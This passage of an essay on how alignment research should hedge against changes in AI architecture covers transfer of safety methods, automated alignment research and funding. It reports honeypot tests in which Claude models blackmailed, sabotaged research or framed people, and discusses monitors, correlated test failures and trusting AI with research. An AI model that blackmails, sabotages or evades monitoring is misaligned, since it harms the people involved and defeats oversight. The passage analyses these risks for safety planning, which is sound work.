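| Side-effect penalties | Developers can train it on a reward | A measure of change in the world | Low |
| Agent foundations | None | Agents close enough to the ideal for the theorems to apply | Low |

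All five address general problems, and none depends on a particular architecture. The interpretability experiments suggest that research may well need to make few assumptions about the network to last, but that is clearly not enough. The third column better explains which work lasted. Unlike side-effect penalties, learning from preferences had what it needed in the new setting, because people can compare two summaries about as easily as two video clips.

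Investment is the main rival explanation. Learning from preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made chatbots pleasant to use. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about making AI more capable would have done almost the same work.

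Money probably explains part of the difference, but the money also came after results. The method already worked on robots and GPT-2 before it had any commercial value, while side-effect researchers were still arguing about what to measure. We can't tell how much progress they would have made with a large budget. We also can't fully separate the two explanations with five lines of research and one change of setting.

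Transfer is also very uneven. T is the share of value that remains after a replacement. It was well above 1 for learning from preferences, because the method became far more valuable in language models than it had been in Atari games. Suppose five results are each worth 1 before a change, and afterwards one is worth 10 and the others 0.2 each. The average T is about 2.2, but the typical result has lost four fifths of its value. An estimate of transfer based on famous results that stayed useful would therefore be much too high for most research.

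### New situations and new architectures

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that some alignment training carries over to situations very unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in honeypots where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

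| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though the user, not the model, had to make the decision in the advice conversations. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test lowered the test score but did little to improve results on the broader assessment, so it may have hidden a problem rather than fixed it.

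Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, and it did not carry over well when the model worked as an agent that used tools. Kutasov and colleagues studied this problem and found that adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even when the user's request didn't require them.

These experiments tested whether learning from advice carries over to a new situation, but not whether it carries over to a new architecture, because the network that learned from the advice was the same one that took the test. A developer who trains a new network from scratch starts without the weights that stored what the first one learned. The developer can reuse the advice data, but someone has to check whether it has the same effect. A direct test would be to train a transformer and a recurrent hybrid on the same text, as the Qwen team did, then train both on the advice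 data and compare their behaviour.

There is some reason to expect the result to hold after a change of layers. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from stories about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. A hybrid pretrained on the same text would probably learn similar associations about how AIs behave, which this training could correct. A system that learned mostly from its own experience might not have those associations, and explanations written in human language might then have little to build on.

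## How researchers should divide their bets

Alignment researchers have to choose projects before they know what kind of AI system will matter most. Most work on the systems we have, while others look for principles that would hold for any system or prepare for one particular alternative. Some hope that today's systems, once aligned well enough, will do most of the later research. These choices reflect different guesses about how long today's approach will last, how much work would carry over to a successor, and how much warning researchers would get before a change.

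### Working on current systems

Paul Christiano set out the case for prosaic alignment in 2016. He believed there was a more than 10 per cent chance that developers would build AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and he thought nobody would know how to align it. Someone who accepts this can't say it is too early to start working on alignment, because they already know roughly what the system would look like.

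Researchers might still guess the details wrong, but Christiano pointed out that there is a limit to how much work this wastes. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on one unknown design choice, and the most likely option has a 50 per cent chance. Someone who works on that option now can expect half the impact of someone who knows the answer, so knowing it would at most double the value of their work. The harm from waiting years to find out could easily outweigh that gain.

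In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo thinks the forecast has proved right, since developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. That supports Christiano's choice of problem, though it doesn't show that his methods solve it.

Google DeepMind openly makes a similar assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future, based mainly on evidence about the years to 2030. They want an "anytime" approach, which developers could put in place quickly if powerful AI arrived early, so they favour methods that fit into today's training and leave slower, more foundational research out of scope.

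Their paradigm is broad, however, and includes any approach that gets its abilities from learning and search with large amounts of computation and data, helped by better algorithms. Their examples of departures from it are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. A switch from transformers to recurrent networks would stay within the paradigm, so we can accept their assumption and still doubt that a particular method will last. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* also accepts the assumption but recommends more uncertainty.

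Shah and colleagues also say that if they were wrong and progress stalled, their plans would matter less, but so would the dangers. If instead a new paradigm took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the team would have to rethink its approach.

### Looking for principles that last

In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued for a different kind of work in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*. His main example is the mathematician Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Momentum, for instance, is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. It also helped physicists find the new theory by narrowing down the laws they had to consider.

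Wentworth uses today's mathematics to look for results simple and general enough to survive a change of paradigm. He compares this with his years in startups, where most code lasted less than a year but knowledge about users stayed valuable. He doesn't advise jumping straight to the next paradigm, since nobody knows enough to identify it.

Wentworth's example from AI is the interpretability team led by Chris Olah, which did impressive work on image networks and then started almost from scratch on transformers. His advice was to look, at a minimum, for tools that work on both.

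He also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Nearly five years later, the leading open language models still use attention. But he expected major changes even if transformers led to AGI, and models that reason at length before answering are arguably such a change. A prediction this loose is hard to prove wrong, so it gives little guidance about when a particular tool will stop working.

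Recognising a lasting principle in advance is harder. Wentworth mostly recommends trusting one's instincts, with simplicity and generality as the main signs. Side-effect penalties and agent foundations were also general, but developers of language models have made little use of either.

### Preparing for brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that a learning algorithm similar to the human brain's will replace language models and lead to superintelligence. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. He considers the cortex a more or less uniform learning system, and the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people invented farming, science and computers with this same brain design.

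Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card even for training. He also thinks that once it does anything impressive, developers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, which could take anywhere from no time to two years. Researchers would therefore have to prepare while the new approach still looked irrelevant. Byrnes is doing so by studying brains, which he can do before anyone builds the dangerous system.

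This plan gives researchers a specific kind of AI to study, which a search for general principles may not. It is also a narrower bet. If current systems have a 40 per cent chance of being replaced, and brain-like AI accounts for half of that chance, the preparation has only a one in five chance of being fully useful. Byrnes himself says he doesn't want to discourage people from planning for language models that reach superintelligence.

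Critics have questioned whether the transition would be sudden. One pointed out that developers could train a brain-like system partly to imitate human text, which should make its progress smoother. Another suspected that the missing ingredient could be added to language models. In either case, researchers would have more warning and could keep more of their existing work.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes a more extreme view of transfer. It agrees that language models show no sign of the hidden, scheming agents that older theories predicted, and concludes that language models are not a path to AGI, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence about later systems. The tests in which models blackmailed fictional engineers weaken the premise, because current models do show at least some of the behaviour those theories described.

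### Getting AI systems to do the research

If today's systems could align their successors, work on aligning today's systems would matter even if none of its methods were used on later ones. Shah and colleagues call this approach bootstrapping and note that it requires a system that really tries to align the next one. Monitoring can stop a misaligned system from doing serious harm, but it can't make the system try its best at research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways.

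There is already some evidence that AI systems can do part of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Scores ranged from 0, if the stronger model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in a further five days, for about $18,000.

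The best method worked almost as well on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but scored only 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic warns that automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported broader success when Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and its best methods also worked on tests it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours working on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

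These results make it harder to agree with Byrnes that language models are ordinary research tools. But Anthropic chose problems with clear scores and reported no tests on a deliberately different architecture. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why good scores may not be enough, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much of alignment consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly in predictable ways. One is inferring from a test how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining many results that share assumptions into one estimate of how safe a system is.

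AI systems trained on human approval would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model would share weights and data, so they might all make the same mistake. In a small example of such similarity, 98 per cent of Claude's proposals for reducing flattery in Anthropic's experiment used the same published technique.

In most sciences, later experiments expose this kind of error. In alignment, the error might appear only after developers had released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train AI systems on easier tasks and predict how well their skill will carry over to harder ones. The other is to divide hard tasks into parts that people can check. They also say that people are bad at judging choices about which research to pursue, so researchers can't simply leave the division of bets to AI.

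### The argument over the handover

A critic argued in the comments on another of Wentworth's essays that many fields advance through small improvements that work together. Better data, optimisers and chips each make AI more capable, and a new architecture such as Mamba can reuse most of them. The critic thought current alignment work might add up in the same way. Wentworth replied that deep learning can progress like this only because somebody has already solved its central problem, and that nobody has done this for alignment.

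He thought it obvious that a new paradigm would invalidate much alignment work before superintelligence arrived. The critic thought this might happen only after AI systems had made human researchers obsolete, in which case those systems could deal with the change.

Wentworth didn't think the order should settle the matter, because people shouldn't hand the whole problem over to AI at that point. He worried about "slop", meaning research that passes a quick review but is wrong. An AI system could produce methods that looked good to its users but failed under the next paradigm. People could recognise the flaw only if they already understood much of what carries over to that paradigm.

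The critic answered that people needn't check whether each result would carry over. They could test the system's judgement and honesty in other ways, and then trust it as they might trust a capable group of people. The critic thought that, with careful use of current methods, the risk from handing over to superintelligent AI might fall to about 25 per cent. Wentworth replied that people could trust such a system only if they could detect slop and make sure its successors stayed aligned, and that this was already the core of the problem.

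How researchers should divide their bets depends mainly on whether people can verify an AI system's judgement before they know how to align a much more capable system. If they can, current methods need to last only until the handover. Otherwise, human researchers need to understand what will still hold afterwards, and Wentworth's search for principles becomes much more valuable. Experiments could narrow the disagreement. For example, researchers could ask AI systems to predict the results of unpublished studies that had surprised human experts.

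### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how persistence and transfer combine. Let p be the probability that current systems persist until the research matters (the first section used p for the probability that they are replaced). Let t be the rate of transfer, meaning that if current systems are replaced, an hour spent on them is worth t hours spent on their replacement. Assume that work on alternatives is worth nothing if current systems persist, and that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of useful effort adds the same value.

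If x is the share of effort that goes to current systems, the expected value is:

p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(1 − x + t × x)

A slightly larger x raises the first term at a rate of p / x and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − p) × (1 − t) / (1 − (1 − t) × x). The best share is where these rates are equal:

x = p / (1 − t), up to a maximum of 100 per cent

In the model, when p is 0.6, the best share for current systems is 60 per cent if nothing transfers (t = 0), 80 per cent if t is 0.25, and 100 per cent if t is 0.4 or more. Whenever p and t add up to 1 or more, the best share for separate preparation is zero.

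These are illustrations, not estimates. Astral Codex Ten gives a one-in-four chance of a major advance within three to five years. Assuming such an advance would replace current systems, p would be about 0.75 over that period. The experiments on transfer suggest that t is high for tests that use only a model's answers and low for detailed maps of its circuits. The best division therefore depends on the kind of research.

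The model also gives a rough threshold for when to search for general principles. Before diminishing returns matter, a unit of current-system work with p at 0.6 and t at 0.25 is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.7. A search for principles that would help equally in both cases is therefore worth more if it is over 70 per cent as productive as specialised work. That is a demanding standard for research that may take years to produce anything usable.

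### Changing the assumptions

The model treats success as equally valuable whichever kind of system arrives. *Foom & Doom 2*, also by Byrnes, argues that brain-like AI would be much harder to align than most researchers who focus on language models think. Suppose research could prevent twice as much harm if current systems were replaced. With t at 0.25, the best share for current systems falls from 80 to 57 per cent. But the danger alone doesn't justify this change, because extra preparation would achieve little if the new system arrived too suddenly for research to make a difference.

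Christiano's view of timing, by contrast, favours work on current systems. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AI came within about 15 years as it would be if AI came later. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and current systems persist in 90 per cent of the early cases and 30 per cent of the late ones. The ordinary average gives a p of 0.6. Weighting the early cases ten times as heavily raises p to 0.85, and with t at 0.25 all the effort should then go to current systems.

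**Starting late** has a disadvantage that the model leaves out. Suppose adequate preparation for a new paradigm takes 50 person-years, which ten people could complete in five years. If the field waits until the paradigm looks important and then has only two years left, one of which goes to training newcomers, it will need 50 people for the remaining year. With only one year's warning, no number of newcomers would be enough, because training would take up the whole year. Shah and colleagues are less worried about this because they expect AI's abilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort, though they accept that the calendar time could be short.

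**Correlated failures** are a reason to spread research even if current systems are certain to persist. Suppose ten safety tests each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, they will all miss it at least 5 per cent of the time, and an eleventh test of the same kind won't help. Adding a separate method with its own 5 per cent chance of failure could reduce the risk to about 0.25 per cent, if its failures are independent of the tests' failures.

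**The field's existing allocation** matters most to someone choosing a project, because the best share applies to the whole field's effort rather than to one person's time. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of people in alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that 95 per cent of effort goes to current systems and that p is 0.6. The last column compares what one more researcher would add by working on alternatives with what they would add by working on current systems.

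| Transfer (t) | Best share for current systems | Value of one more researcher on alternatives, relative to current systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.7 times |
| 0.1 | 67% | 3.0 times |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.4 times |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.9 times |

Someone who thinks most effort should go to current systems can therefore do more good by working on alternatives. But the advantage almost disappears if a quarter or more of current work would transfer. The advantage also depends on the new researcher being equally productive in either area, which is doubtful when an alternative has few teachers, no established tests and no system to experiment on.

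Automation strengthens the case for people doing unusual work. Anthropic argues that when researchers work on well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgement. If AI systems take over the well-specified problems, they will mostly work on current systems, where scores are easiest to calculate. People should then devote a larger share of their effort to other work.

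### What late improvement and spillover change

Late improvements to an incumbent technology can raise p by delaying its replacement. Suppose a challenger is equally likely to take over at any time in the next ten years, and the research will matter in five years. Current systems have a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long. If improvements delay the takeover by one year, about as long as the carburettor makers gained, the chance rises to 60 per cent. With t at 0.25, the best share for current systems rises from 67 to 80 per cent.

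Steady progress in the current paradigm can reduce investment in others even when that progress isn't a response to a threat. Shah and colleagues expect this because a new approach is riskier, takes longer to pay off and could make existing equipment obsolete. But they also point out that cheaper alternatives become more attractive as the current approach gets more expensive.

Forecasters should raise p only if the improvement exceeds what they already expected. A delay that depends on the challenger not being ready, as with the lithography machine DUV 248, could end abruptly once somebody solves the challenger's problems.

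Spillover mainly affects t. When developers put recurrent layers into a transformer, alignment researchers can study those layers years before anyone builds a leading model without attention. The tools they develop for the hybrid may also work on its successor. Studying hybrids would help much less with an algorithm that learned like a brain, because borrowed layers reveal little about a new way of learning.

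Spillover also undermines the model's assumption that work on alternatives is worthless if current systems persist. Let u be the share of that work's value that transfers back. The best share for current systems becomes:

x = p / (1 − t) − (1 − p) × u / (1 − u)

If p is 0.6 and both kinds of transfer are 0.25, the best share falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Work on a recurrent hybrid probably has a high u, since several leading models are already hybrids, while u is probably lower for work on brain-like AI.

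### Practical hedges

The easiest hedge is to repeat an experiment on a second architecture. Someone who has tested a probe on a transformer can train another on an open recurrent hybrid to test a change of layers, and then one on a model that developers have converted to diffusion to test a change of training. Anthropic similarly advises testing automated research on several domains and datasets.

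Such experiments also help researchers decide how to divide their effort. Suppose p is 0.6, and t is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Researchers who don't know which value is right should put about 71 per cent of their effort into current systems. If they knew t, they should put in 60 per cent if it is 0 and 100 per cent if it is 0.5. In the model, knowing t would be worth up to about 6 per cent of the field's budget. A few replications would cost far less, although they would probably only reduce the uncertainty.

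Authors can also state what their results depend on. Shah and colleagues do this for a company's whole programme, but in a single paper it could take just a few sentences. Authors might write that a method needs attention layers, readable reasoning or weights that stay fixed after release, so that later researchers know what to check first.

Writing assumptions down also makes it harder for researchers to adjust the argument to fit the work they already want to do. Ngo warns in *What just happened?* that people can easily invent reasons why their favourite research is valuable at the margin, because the future could go in so many ways. The allocation model can be abused in the same way, since a researcher can choose a t of 0.4 to justify studying transformers or a t of 0 to justify studying brains.

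Triggers for switching are useful if researchers agree on them in advance and say what they would do. Some reasonable ones are:

- A model without attention matches the leading models on recall from very long texts. Interpretability teams would then move their main experiments to that design.
- A system keeps improving for months by changing its own weights during use. Safety testers would stop treating an assessment made at release as valid for the system's whole life.
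- A small system that doesn't learn by imitating people acquires language or starts doing useful research with little computing power. That would be early support for Byrnes, and the field would expand work on brain-like AI at once.
- Models solve hard problems without writing out useful reasoning. Developers would rely less on monitors that read text.

Shah and colleagues similarly recommend watching how well AI systems learn new things during use, since rapid learning could invalidate safety training. But if Byrnes is right, a trigger based on sales or benchmark rankings would come far too late. The trigger would have to be a small demonstration, and some people would already have to know the subject well enough to recognise one.

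### How funders spread their money

The largest AI companies pay for much of alignment research and have commercial reasons to focus on their own models. Google DeepMind's published approach and the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team both favour work that developers can use soon. Byrnes's figure of 95 per cent is consistent with this, but it is a guess about what people expect and doesn't measure how funders divide their grants.

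Charities and governments should therefore consider what companies already pay for. Suppose companies provide 90 per cent of the field's money and spend all of it on current systems, while a foundation provides the other 10 per cent. If the best overall share for current systems is 80 per cent, the foundation gets the field closest to that target by spending all its money on alternatives and general principles, rather than dividing its own grants 80–20. Current systems would still receive 90 per cent of the field's money.

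That conclusion depends on whether there are good projects to fund. A neglected subject may have few capable researchers, and if funding grows faster than they can train others, it will support weaker work. Companies may also neglect research on current systems that could embarrass them, such as independent testing, so a foundation can have good reasons to pay for that too.

A funder could keep some money in reserve until one of the triggers occurs. But newcomers need years to learn a field, so some of the money has to support small groups before their subject looks important.
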